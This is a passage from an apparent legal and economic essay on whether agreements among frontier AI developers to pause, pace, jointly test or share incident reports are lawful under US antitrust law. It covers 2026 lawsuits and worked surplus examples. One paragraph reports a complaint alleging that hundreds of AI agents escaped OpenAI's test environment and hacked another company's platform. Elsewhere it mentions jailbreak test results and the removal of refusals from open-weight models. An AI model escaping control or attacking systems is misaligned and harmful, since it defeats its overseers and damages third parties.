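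An older case, *Interstate Circuit* (1939), is friendlier to plaintiffs. The manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients, asking them to insist on minimum ticket prices when their films later played in cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied. Nobody proved that they had discussed the request with each other, but the Court found an agreement because each had taken part knowing that the others had received the same invitation.

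An executive who publicly endorses a rival's plan to slow down could fall under either precedent. Much depends on whether the executive's company then does something that would make sense only if its rivals were doing it too.

### Slower development as a restriction of output

The usual authority on output limits is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The college athletic association had limited how many football games its members could show on television, and the universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued. The Supreme Court said that price fixing and output limits between competitors are "ordinarily condemned as a matter of law." Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, relies on this passage to warn that a court could treat a coordinated pause as illegal per se.

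The Court did not apply the per se rule in that case, however. It reasoned, as it later did in *Alston*, that sports teams have to agree on some things, and it cited Bork's book in support. It then struck down the television plan under the rule of reason, because the plan had reduced the number of broadcasts and raised their price. The case supports Felstead's general proposition, but it shows that a court may decline to apply the per se rule to an output limit if the product requires cooperation. Developers would have to explain why their own product requires it.

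A pause also differs from the football plan because it may not reduce sales. Developers that stop training new models can keep selling the old ones, and subscriptions may keep rising, but buyers lose the improvements they would otherwise have had. Bork's definition of efficiency covers this loss, because he considered a firm more efficient if it made a more valuable product at the same cost. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, likewise lists "suppression of innovation" and output restriction among the harms that it says should determine whether a collaboration is lawful.

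Such an agreement can hurt buyers even if the price doesn't change. Suppose demand is *P* = 100 − *Q*, as in the earlier example, the price is 50, and each unit costs 40 to supply. An improvement would cost the developers 300 in total and make every unit worth 10 more to its buyer, so demand would become *P* = 110 − *Q*. Under competition, all the developers improve, because any that didn't would lose its customers to the others. If they agree not to improve, the price stays at 50, but buyers go without the added value.

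| | Units sold | Consumer surplus | Sellers' margin | Development cost | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers improve the product | 60 | 1,800 | 600 | 300 | 2,100 |
| Developers agree not to | 50 | 1,250 | 500 | 0 | 1,750 |

The developers save 300 and give up only 100 in margin, so they gain 200. Buyers lose 550 while paying the same price as before. If the improvement had cost 700, because each developer was spending heavily just to keep up with the others, the agreement would have raised total surplus by 50, but buyers would still have lost 550. The agreement would then pass Bork's test even though his rule prohibits it, as the merger did in the earlier example.

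Two antitrust cases against carmakers are an awkward precedent for agreements to slow AI development. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting anything, so no court decided whether the per se rule applied. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million over a similar agreement on cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. Both cases concerned technology that protected the public. AI developers who agree on a pause would say that they are protecting the public by holding technology back. That is a serious reply, but their agreement would have the same legal form, because rivals would still be agreeing on how quickly to improve what they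 sell.

### Naked or ancillary

A football team needs an opponent, but a developer can train and sell a model without any help from its rivals. If developers promise each other to stop training and do nothing else together, the promise is a naked restraint. Sincere fear of a disaster would not make it ancillary, because there is no joint business for it to serve. (Whether safety could excuse it in some other way is a separate question, and *Professional Engineers*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, makes that defence difficult.)

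The developers' best chance under Bork's rule is to attach the pause to a joint activity that needs it. Suppose they run a shared testing programme in which everyone must report failures. A developer that reports a failure and stops work gives its rivals a lead, so it has a reason to test less rigorously or hide failures. If all of them stop whenever one reports a failure, each loses less by reporting honestly, and the programme works better. Bork reasoned similarly in *Rothery* that Atlas would have spent less on its reputation if its agents could use it for their own jobs.

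It is difficult to show that the programme needs the pause. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without promising to pause any work, which suggests that such a programme can run without one. But they tested only models already on sale, so neither company risked falling behind its competitors by reporting what it found. The argument for a pause is stronger for unreleased models. A judge would still ask whether a less restrictive measure would be enough, such as delaying the release of models that share the dangerous capability while letting research on them continue.

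Even an ancillary pause would be judged by the market share of the developers who joined it. A pause among developers with 6% of the market, Atlas's share in *Rothery*, would be lawful but useless, because the other developers would carry on. Anthropic has similarly said that stopping alone would only "change who the front-runner is." A pause reduces the danger only if it includes nearly everyone who could build the dangerous model, and a group that large can restrict output.

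### Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out the most detailed design for a pause in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. Developers investigate the capability and put safeguards in place.
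5. Work resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

Most of the legal trouble comes from telling other developers about the failure and having them stop too.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes the developers pause. Felstead assesses the legal risk of each, and applying Bork's rule leads to broadly similar conclusions.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Felstead's view of the risk | Bork's rule |
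|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Lawful |
| Contractual | A promise to each other | High, with a danger of per se treatment | Illegal if naked |
| Shared auditor | Contracts with one auditor, which runs the tests and calls the pauses | More defensible than a direct contract, but still risky | Depends on what the developers have promised each other |
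| Legally required | A statute | The problem largely disappears | Does not apply |

Although each developer signs only with the auditor, Felstead thinks a court could still treat the arrangement as an agreement among the developers, because one company's failed test stops another company's work. The auditor resembles the hub of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which rivals coordinate through a common partner. In the legally required version, developers comply with a statute and make no agreement. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but sees no sign that Congress will pass such a law soon.

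### Why a pause that works is easy to prove

Voluntary agreements to slow or limit AI development are the safest legally but have the worst record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with risks to human survival, published an open letter asking developers to pause large training runs for six months, and tens of thousands of people signed it. Felstead notes that no developer stopped, since none could be confident that the others would.

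A pause can give developers that confidence only if it has binding commitments, notice of failed tests, a way to check that everyone has stopped, and some penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also establish "the existence and terms" of an agreement. A written commitment is direct evidence of one. Notices would show that companies learned about their rivals' unreleased products and changed their own plans in response. Inspections and penalties would show that a developer was not acting alone, because a company following only its own policy would not let a competitor's inspectors count its running chips or agree to pay a rival for departing from that policy.

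Cartels also need enforcement terms, because every member can profit by cheating. In *Addyston*, the pipe makers' bidding arrangements became evidence against them. In Askell and colleagues' game, a penalty for cheating makes it worthwhile for developers to take care, but a plaintiff's lawyer would cite the clause setting that penalty as evidence against them.

If developers kept the arrangement vague, the pause would be weaker and their motives would look worse. A published contract with precise limits is easier to condemn as an agreement, but it is also easier to defend as an ancillary restraint because a judge can see how far it goes.

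### From Anthropic's June essay to the September lawsuit

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute published an essay about AI systems that might design their own successors. In it, Anthropic wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. For this to happen, it wrote, several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes.

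That statement was not an agreement, because nobody had accepted it. A conditional offer can still draw FTC scrutiny under the FTC Act. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had used a call with investors to tell the company's main rival the terms on which Valassis would end a price war. The FTC did not allege that the rival had accepted. An essay about public safety that asks for a broad public process has a similar structure, but it is a much weaker case than a call about coupon prices.

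In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. The letter cannot itself have violated antitrust law, because the Supreme Court held in *Noerr* (1961) that rivals may petition the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition between them.

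On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for "industry-wide coordination" to limit the rate of progress. In the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) writes that Amodei foresaw the antitrust problem. He wanted the government to mediate, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation. On September 15, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

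### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Three days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs are from Florida and California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They bring one claim, under section 1, and seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

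The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on executives' public statements. According to Levine's (2026) summary of the complaint in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI shared Amodei's proposal within about an hour and wrote "Dario is right." Altman endorsed the call to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would take the first step Amodei had proposed. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and connected it to an industry standards body he had proposed in July. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and these replies as acceptances. They also allege that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July.

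*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on the exchange about a waiver. They argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows the companies intended to go ahead regardless. The complaint includes no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and it does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

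The plaintiffs object to the companies deciding the pace of development together, but not to any company slowing down by itself or to all of them asking Congress for regulation. They argue that subscribers pay for access to the best models and a steady supply of improvements, so a subscriber who pays the same monthly price for slower improvement has been overcharged. In the table above, this loss leaves buyers 550 worse off even though the price stays at 50.

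### How strong the claim is

Nobody seriously disputes that the executives made supportive remarks, but it is much harder to show that they agreed to anything. "Dario is right" specifies no training run, date or limit, and a person can agree that there is a problem without promising to act on it. The companies also have an obvious alternative explanation under *Twombly*, that each was independently worried about losing control of its models. The alleged working group and Lehane's confirmation make this more than a case about similar opinions, but the public record does not show whether those weeks of work concerned the pace of development or something like how to test models for hacking ability, which rivals may discuss without agreeing to slow down.

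SpaceXAI has the best chance of getting out of the lawsuit early. Lehane named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind as OpenAI's partners, so the case against SpaceXAI appears to rest mainly on Musk's post. The plaintiffs can respond by citing *Interstate Circuit*, since Amodei publicly invited the whole industry and Musk publicly accepted. But the film distributors in that case had also changed their contracts, so the plaintiffs would need to show that SpaceXAI did something comparable.

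Damages are another weakness in the plaintiffs' case. They sued six days after the essay appeared, and they concede that no effect on products has shown up yet, because development takes months. An agreement can violate section 1 before anyone acts on it, but a customer has to suffer an injury before collecting damages. Even if products are affected later, an economist would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement, and forecasts of progress in this industry are often badly wrong. An injunction is easier to obtain because the plaintiffs need only show that the agreement threatens them with a loss. They argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release.

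The defendants had not responded by October 3, when Levine last updated his account. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court has scheduled a first case conference for December 23. Press reports mention no ruling since then. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that, in a separate case about Microsoft's cloud deal with OpenAI, a federal judge in California dismissed ChatGPT users' antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration. That claim concerned a vertical restraint, so its dismissal is weak evidence of whether *Buist* will survive.

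Bork's rule would make the legal part of *Buist* simple. If the plaintiffs prove that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and did nothing else together, the agreement is naked and therefore illegal. If the companies agreed only on how to run tests, the claim fails. For any agreement between these two, the outcome depends on evidence that the companies still hold.

The same developers also face legal pressure to be more careful. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court over incidents in which AI agents acted outside human control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) first alleges that hundreds of agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July and hacked another company's platform, days before OpenAI noticed.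 The two lawsuits do not make conflicting demands, since each developer can take more care by itself, though at the risk of falling behind.

### Agreed limits and how to measure them

Despite the lawsuit, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on November 30 that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's report *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) adds that OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

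Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

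A defendant in *Buist* could cite this exchange as evidence that no agreement existed, because companies that had settled on a limit would not still be arguing over how to measure it. A plaintiff could call the exchange a negotiation. Both readings are plausible, but neither post shows that anyone has accepted a limit.

Kaplan's worry about gaming is familiar from the economics of cartels. When airlines could not compete on fares, they competed on meals and the number of flights. A cap on perplexity would similarly lead developers to work on whatever the cap did not measure. Buyers would then lose less than one might expect from the agreement, because products would keep improving in other ways, but the public would also gain less safety. A better measure would increase both the loss to buyers and the gain in safety, and would make the agreement more clearly a restriction of output.

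### The cryptography statement

In early December the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, after the companies told the government about weaknesses their models had found. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on December 5, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

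A joint statement does not prove a joint decision. Each company had good reasons to restrict access to such findings whatever the other did, and both were dealing with the same government agency. *Twombly* recognizes that companies can act alike for independent reasons like these. But the companies must have communicated to write the statement, and a court could ask whether each remains free to drop its restrictions. If both are free to do so, there is no agreement for Bork's rule to prohibit.

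Suppose the companies had promised each other to keep the restrictions. They would have agreed to withhold a feature that some lawful customers want, including security researchers who test encryption. The agency's request would not protect them, because the Supreme Court held in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that informal approval from officials gives no immunity. The companies could argue that the restriction is ancillary to a joint effort to disclose the weaknesses safely. Security researchers often keep a flaw secret until others have had time to fix it, and neither company could do this reliably if the other might publish first. That is a good argument for withholding the findings for a limited time, but a weaker one for permanently limiting what the models will do for customers.

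Closed groups raise a different problem because they withhold information from outsiders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gives selected organizations early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws. An essay in ProMarket calls the programme a "concerted action" and argues that excluding everyone else could amount to an illegal refusal to deal. Restricting cryptography findings could similarly disadvantage outside researchers. But publishing them widely would also help attackers, and most people who depend on encryption are ordinary customers who would rather the attacks stayed secret. A judge who classified the agreement as a naked restraint would not consider these benefits of secrecy.

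### The triggered pause and the capability ceiling

Of the two sample pacing agreements, the pause triggered by a failed evaluation has the better claim to be lawful. It starts only after a test finds a problem, and it ends when adequate safeguards exist. If the developers also run the tests and design the safeguards together, the pause can protect that work by ensuring that no developer gains from hiding a failure or leaving the repairs to others. The argument against it is that it also stops companies whose models have passed. Such a company may have spent more on safety than its rivals, and the agreement takes away the lead it earned.

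The sample agreement, as written, commits the developers only to notify each other and stop, so Bork's rule would prohibit it. A version with a real joint testing and repair programme, limited to models that share the dangerous capability, could count as ancillary. A judge would still have to weigh the safety work against the delayed products, because the developers' combined market share is large. Each developer could avoid most of the legal risk by promising only to withhold its own failed models, though this would do much less to slow a race.

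The agreed ceiling on capability is an easier case, and Bork's rule prohibits it. The ceiling serves no joint activity and applies whether or not anyone has found a danger. It keeps the best products off the market because the companies that would have made them agreed not to. Its defenders can reply that tests may miss a danger until it is too late, and that a fixed ceiling is harder to argue around than a judgment about whether a model passed a test. Developers would also keep competing below the ceiling on price, speed and reliability.

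Altman and Brockman's proposal falls between these two. It begins as a ceiling, but a developer can exceed each limit by showing that its safeguards are good enough. Much then depends on who judges the safeguards. If competitors do, they will have a commercial reason to find fault with them, and can keep a rival's better model off the market by doing so.

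## Joint evaluations, safety standards and shared incident reports

Developers can write common safety tests, agree on technical standards, and tell each other about accidents and security flaws without promising to limit what they develop or release. Bork's rule should allow most of this work, because the work produces something useful and usually leaves each developer free to compete.

Suppose a test for dangerous behaviour costs 12 to build and is worth 5 to each of four developers. None would build it alone, but if they share the cost, each pays 3 for something worth 5. Bork would call this a gain in productive efficiency. The agreement doesn't limit what any of them sells, so it is lawful without a judge needing to consider ancillary restraints or the developers' large combined market share.

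A developer that opens an unreleased model to a rival's testers will want the rival to promise not to train its models on the answers. This promise restricts competition a little, but it is ancillary if it covers only material from the tests, because without it the developer would keep the model closed. The four developers might also refuse to share their test with companies that didn't help pay for it. Bork's reasoning in *Rothery* supports that too, though the refusal does more harm if customers start requiring a pass and outsiders can't take the test.

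The joint work also has to avoid setting prices or dividing customers. In Felstead's example, two developers agree on a minimum price for their safest models to fund more safety research. That is price fixing, however they spend the money. Developers can divide up the testing, with one studying biological risks and another hacking, but if they also agree that one will sell to businesses and the other to consumers, they have divided the market.

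### The 2025 joint evaluation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) published its results on August 27, comparing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models so the tests could run properly.

In one test, models had to keep a password secret while testers tried to trick them into revealing it. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 scored perfectly. The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. On questions that tested whether models make things up, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70%, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for traits including flattery, self-preservation and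 willingness to help with misuse, and found o3 and o4-mini broadly in line with its own models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

These comparisons are rough. OpenAI knew its own models much better than Anthropic's, and it barely adapted its tests. In one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude hostile conversations that human testers had developed against OpenAI's models. Claude did well, but it may have had weaknesses that those conversations did not reveal.

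Bork's rule would easily allow this joint evaluation. Neither company promised to fix a fault or delay a product, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, before it published the results. Publication also helped buyers compare two competing products, which strengthens competition. OpenAI found the exercise fairly simple to run but thought more standardized tools would make the next one easier. Standardization brings more legal risk, because developers then have to agree on what counts as a good result.

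### The Frontier Model Forum

Much of the regular cooperation goes through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading developers launched in July 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI does not belong, and neither does any start-up. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* divides into three categories:

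- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting training data
- threats, such as people or groups trying to steal or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern," such as skill at hacking or at helping to design biological weapons

The last category is the most commercially sensitive, because a developer that warns its rivals about a dangerous new skill in its next model also tells them roughly how good that model is.

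The Frontier Model Forum has not published the agreement. Felstead notes that very few details of how the sharing works are public, so an outsider can't tell whether members must report anything, how quickly, or who removes commercial information before a report goes out. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* lists collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols among the things members had shared. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either research or an attack. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and said its procedures complied with antitrust law.

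The Forum's members seem cautious about antitrust law. Chinese companies have copied American models by distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors helped develop a bill on the subject, quotes testimony by the Forum's director, Chris Meserole. He said that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Companies have an interest in blaming the law for a lack of cooperation when they might not want to cooperate anyway, as the essay partly concedes when it mentions competitive pressure and personal rivalries. But the Forum asked for clearer protections in a May 2026 brief, and the caution about distillation is hard to explain by rivalry alone, since distillation hurts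 every member.

### Standards that exclude a rival

A standard can do more harm than a test because buyers, insurers and governments may refuse products that don't meet it. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a dispute over conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through buildings. Nearly all conduit was steel in 1980, when a maker of plastic conduit asked a fire-safety association to approve its product in the national electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt as law.

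The largest steel conduit maker and its allies spent more than $100,000 recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. They directed the voters at the meeting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition to plastic. A jury awarded the plastic company $3.8 million in lost profits, before trebling.

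Scientists had some reason to fear that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The jury found that the main defendant among the steel makers acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, and that it had broken none of the association's rules. The Supreme Court decided only whether the defendant had the immunity that protects lobbying. It held that the defendant did not, because the steel makers had cast the deciding votes themselves instead of trying to persuade an independent body. The Court added that safety standards can help competition if they rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and the procedures stop interested members from biasing the result.

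Bork's rule could treat the packed vote as predation, because the vote kept a rival out without serving customers better. But Bork prohibited only deliberate predation, and a judge would have to decide how to treat a company that feared both the fumes from plastic conduit and competition from it. It may help to ask whether a narrower rule would have dealt with the danger. The association approved plastic conduit for buildings under three storeys in its 1984 code, which suggests that it could have approved the same limited use in 1981.

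A similar dispute could arise over open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Developers that sell access to closed models could write a standard requiring every developer to monitor how customers use its model and to block misuse. No developer can do that once people run the model on their own computers. The safety concern is real, because users can also cheaply remove a downloaded model's trained refusals, but the standard would protect the closed-model developers from low-priced competition. A standard that set a level of acceptable risk and left the method to each developer would at least let open-weight developers try to comply.

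### When a failed test keeps a product off the market

In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a trade association's seal of approval for gas burners that passed its tests. A manufacturer alleged that its competitors influenced the tests, that the association had wrongly refused to approve its burners, and that two gas distributors in the association would not supply gas for them. The Court held that the trial judge should not have dismissed the case, but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

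A burner may still find buyers without a seal, but not without a gas supply. AI developers depend in much the same way on computing capacity, which Forum members Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out. If they agreed to refuse capacity to any developer whose model failed a Forum test, a mistaken or biased test could put a competitor out of business.

*Allied Tube* supports a distinction between agreeing on a standard and jointly enforcing it, with joint enforcement attracting stricter scrutiny. Developers can lawfully agree on how to measure a danger and publish the scores, leaving each customer free to refuse a model that scored badly and each developer free to hold its own model back. But if the developers promise each other not to launch a model that fails, they have limited output, and the agreement raises the same problems as a pause.

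### Reports that reveal prices or release dates

Competitors can soften competition by telling each other what they are about to do, even if they promise nothing. Suppose a developer can launch a rough product now and earn 6, or spend three months improving it. If it waits, it earns 10 unless a rival launches first, in which case it earns nothing. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will launch first, waiting is worth 5, so it launches now. But suppose it first receives an incident report showing that the rival's model has a serious fault. It now puts the chance of being beaten at 10%, which makes waiting worth 9, so it waits.

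Buyers get the product three months later because of the incident report. The product may also be safer if the developer spends some of that time on testing, which is one reason safety advocates want developers to share more. An antitrust court would count the delay as a harm to buyers and might not count the added safety unless buyers valued it.

The main precedent on such exchanges is *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), in which the U.S. Supreme Court condemned an exchange of price information among makers of cardboard boxes. On request, each would tell a competitor the latest price it had charged or quoted a particular customer. They had not agreed to follow each other's prices, prices were falling, and the number of manufacturers had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years. The Court still found that the exchange kept prices within a narrow range, because the boxes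 were nearly identical and the 18 defendants sold about 90% of them.

Justice Fortas joined the majority but wrote separately that exchanging prices is not illegal per se, and the Court confirmed this in 1978. Judges therefore look at what kind of information the companies exchange and how many sellers there are. There are only a few frontier developers, which counts against them. But their products differ more than cardboard boxes do, so knowing a rival's price would not lead as directly to matching it. Exchanging release dates may be more dangerous than exchanging prices. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Column Co. v. United States* (1921), the government objected particularly to hardwood producers exchanging estimates of future production. A list of planned launches would give AI developers much the same information.

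The Justice Department's recent case against Agri Stats shows which kinds of information sharing enforcers now accept and which they oppose. Agri Stats collected prices, costs and output from meat processors and sent them back in detailed reports that meat buyers could not get. Under a settlement the department proposed in May 2026, Agri Stats must stop issuing sales reports, make most of its other information available to buyers, and observe limits on how recent its data are. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) explains that reports on costs and output may continue, but without figures for individual companies or plants. The law firm WSGR adds that the terms ban rankings and other features that could help processors work out which competitor a figure belongs to.

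These remedies suit meat prices better than safety incidents. A business can still use an average price that is a year old, but a jailbreak warning is of little use after a year, and several jailbreaks can't be meaningfully averaged. One Justice Department official called it "a significant red flag" when companies share with competitors what they keep from everyone else. The Forum does this, but it has a better reason than the meat processors had, because making its reports public could help attackers.

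It makes more sense to separate a report's technical content from its commercial content. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* considers non-economic data unlikely to cause trouble, while information about future prices and production could help companies collude. On that basis, an incident report would divide roughly as follows.

| Content of the report | Value for safety | What a rival learns about the business |
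|---|---|---|
| How an attack or failure works | High | Little |
| Which safeguard stopped it | High | Some technical know-how |
| A dangerous skill in an unreleased model | High | How advanced the next product is |
| The planned release date | Usually low | When to launch, and whether to hurry |
| Names of affected customers | Low, except to the customers | Which customers might switch |
| Prices or profit margins | None | How hard to compete on price |

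A developer can leave out the last three without much loss. The dangerous skill is harder to leave out, because what makes the warning sensitive is also part of what makes it useful. An independent intermediary could remove the developer's name and describe the skill without saying how well the model performs. But with only a few companies at the frontier, the others might still guess whose model it was.

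The law is more favourable when companies exchange information to protect themselves from fraud. In a 1925 case, cement makers had told each other about specific deliveries because contractors were tricking them into supplying more cheap cement than a job required. The Supreme Court allowed this, and the majority in *Container* distinguished it from an ordinary exchange of prices. Developers who share the network addresses and behaviour of accounts they suspect of distillation could make a similar argument, since distillers often get access by deception. They could not rely on the cement case if they then agreed which customers to refuse.

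### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress has reduced the legal risk for some joint research. It passed a law for research ventures in 1984, extended it to joint production in 1993 and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, then added standards development organizations in 2004. The covered activities include experiments, testing prototypes, and collecting and exchanging research information, so a joint evaluation suite easily fits within them.

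Under the Act, courts must judge a covered venture by the rule of reason, even in a case under state antitrust law. A venture that notifies the government is liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. A defendant that wins can recover its legal fees only if the claim was frivolous or brought in bad faith.

Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, the parties send the Justice Department and the FTC a short notification that says who they are and what the venture is for, and the government publishes a notice in the Federal Register. A standards organization must file within 90 days of starting work on a standard and describe the scope of that work. The lower damages apply only to conduct the notice describes. Judges can apply the rule of reason to a venture that never filed.

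The Act does not cover exchanges of price, cost or sales information that the venture doesn't reasonably need, or agreements that restrict what members sell. It therefore doesn't cover a pause. The government and customers can still sue. Felstead notes that the rule-of-reason protection applies to people "making or performing a contract," which may leave out informal cooperation. For example, an engineer who finds a serious flaw and calls a counterpart at another company has no contract to rely on. The Forum's signed agreement could solve this for its members if its terms are broad enough.

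To qualify for protection under the 2004 amendment, a standards body must use open procedures, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. A group of six large companies probably wouldn't qualify, though its members could still file as a research venture. The amendment also protects only the standards body, not the companies that take part in it, so the steel makers in *Allied Tube* would still owe triple damages today.

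### The evaluation suite and the incident reports

Bork's rule allows the joint evaluation suite, one of the eight sample agreements, because the suite does not limit what the developers release. The members should still let outside experts help choose the tests and let other developers take them. If customers or regulators begin to require a pass, a suite that started as a research tool will give its members some control over who can compete, even if their agreement has not changed.

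Shared incident reports are lawful under the rule if they contain only technical information and the developers make no promises about how they will respond. Reports on public models should cause little difficulty. Reports of near misses in unreleased models are riskier to share but more valuable, since a warning before launch can prevent an accident instead of only explaining it afterward. Developers could send those reports through an intermediary that removes release plans and passes on only what others need to test for the same fault.

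## Vertical agreements on model access, cloud computing and outside testing

AI developers rent computing capacity from cloud providers, sell access to their models to companies that build applications, and let outside testers look for faults. Most of these arrangements are vertical agreements, and Bork would have allowed nearly all of them, even those that shut other companies out. He relied on an economic argument about what a monopolist can gain from such agreements, which depends on conditions that the AI industry may not meet.

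### Why a monopolist can take its profit only once

Judges used to worry that a company with a monopoly in one product could use exclusive contracts to win a second monopoly in a neighbouring product. Bork replied that the second monopoly would usually add nothing to the company's profit. Suppose one developer has the only good model, which costs 40 per unit to supply, and many competing companies turn it into an application at no further cost. Demand for the application is again *P* = 100 − *Q*. The developer charges 70, competition keeps the price of the application at 70 too, and the developer earns 30 on each of 30 units, or 900. If it also took control of the applications, its most profitable price would still be 70, and it would still earn 900.

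Bork applied the same reasoning to exclusivity in discussing a 1922 case in which a dress-pattern maker forbade a Boston shop to stock competing patterns. The pattern maker could already charge the shop everything its patterns were worth, so it could not, he wrote, "charge it again in exclusivity the retailer does not wish to grant." To get exclusivity, it had to offer a lower price or something else of value, and Bork thought it would do so only if exclusivity made its distribution cheaper or better.

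He also thought that suppliers limit their distributors to prevent free-riding, in which one company benefits from work that another paid for. A consulting firm might spend weeks showing a hospital how to use a model safely, only for the hospital to buy access from a discount reseller. The developer can prevent this by giving the consulting firm an exclusive territory. It has no reason to let the firm charge more unless service improves, because a higher mark-up alone would reduce the developer's sales. But the economist William Comanor pointed out in 1985 that the supplier cares most about customers whom the extra service would win over, while customers who would have bought anyway pay more for help they don't need.

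### Two mark-ups instead of one

Vertical agreements can do more good when the application maker also has market power. Suppose only one company can make the application. The developer charges it a price *w* per unit, and the company adds its own mark-up and sells (100 − *w*)/2 units. The developer foresees this and sets *w* at 70, which maximizes its profit of (*w* − 40) × (100 − *w*)/2. The application maker then sells 15 units at 85. If the two companies instead agree on the final price, they maximize their combined profit by selling 30 units at 70.

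| | Price | Units sold | Companies' joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mark-ups | 85 | 15 | 675 | 112.5 | 787.5 |
| Vertical agreement | 70 | 30 | 900 | 450 | 1,350 |

Each company's mark-up reduces the other's sales, and neither takes that into account when it acts alone. An agreement can therefore benefit both companies and their customers, although the customers still pay 70 for something that costs 40.

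The companies don't need exclusivity to achieve this. The developer can sell access at its cost of 40 and charge a fixed fee. The application maker will then choose a price of 70 on its own, and any fee between 450 and 675 leaves both companies better off than before. Avoiding double mark-ups is a good reason to tolerate fixed fees and price caps, but a weak reason to allow a contract that keeps other companies out.

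### How far the courts followed Bork

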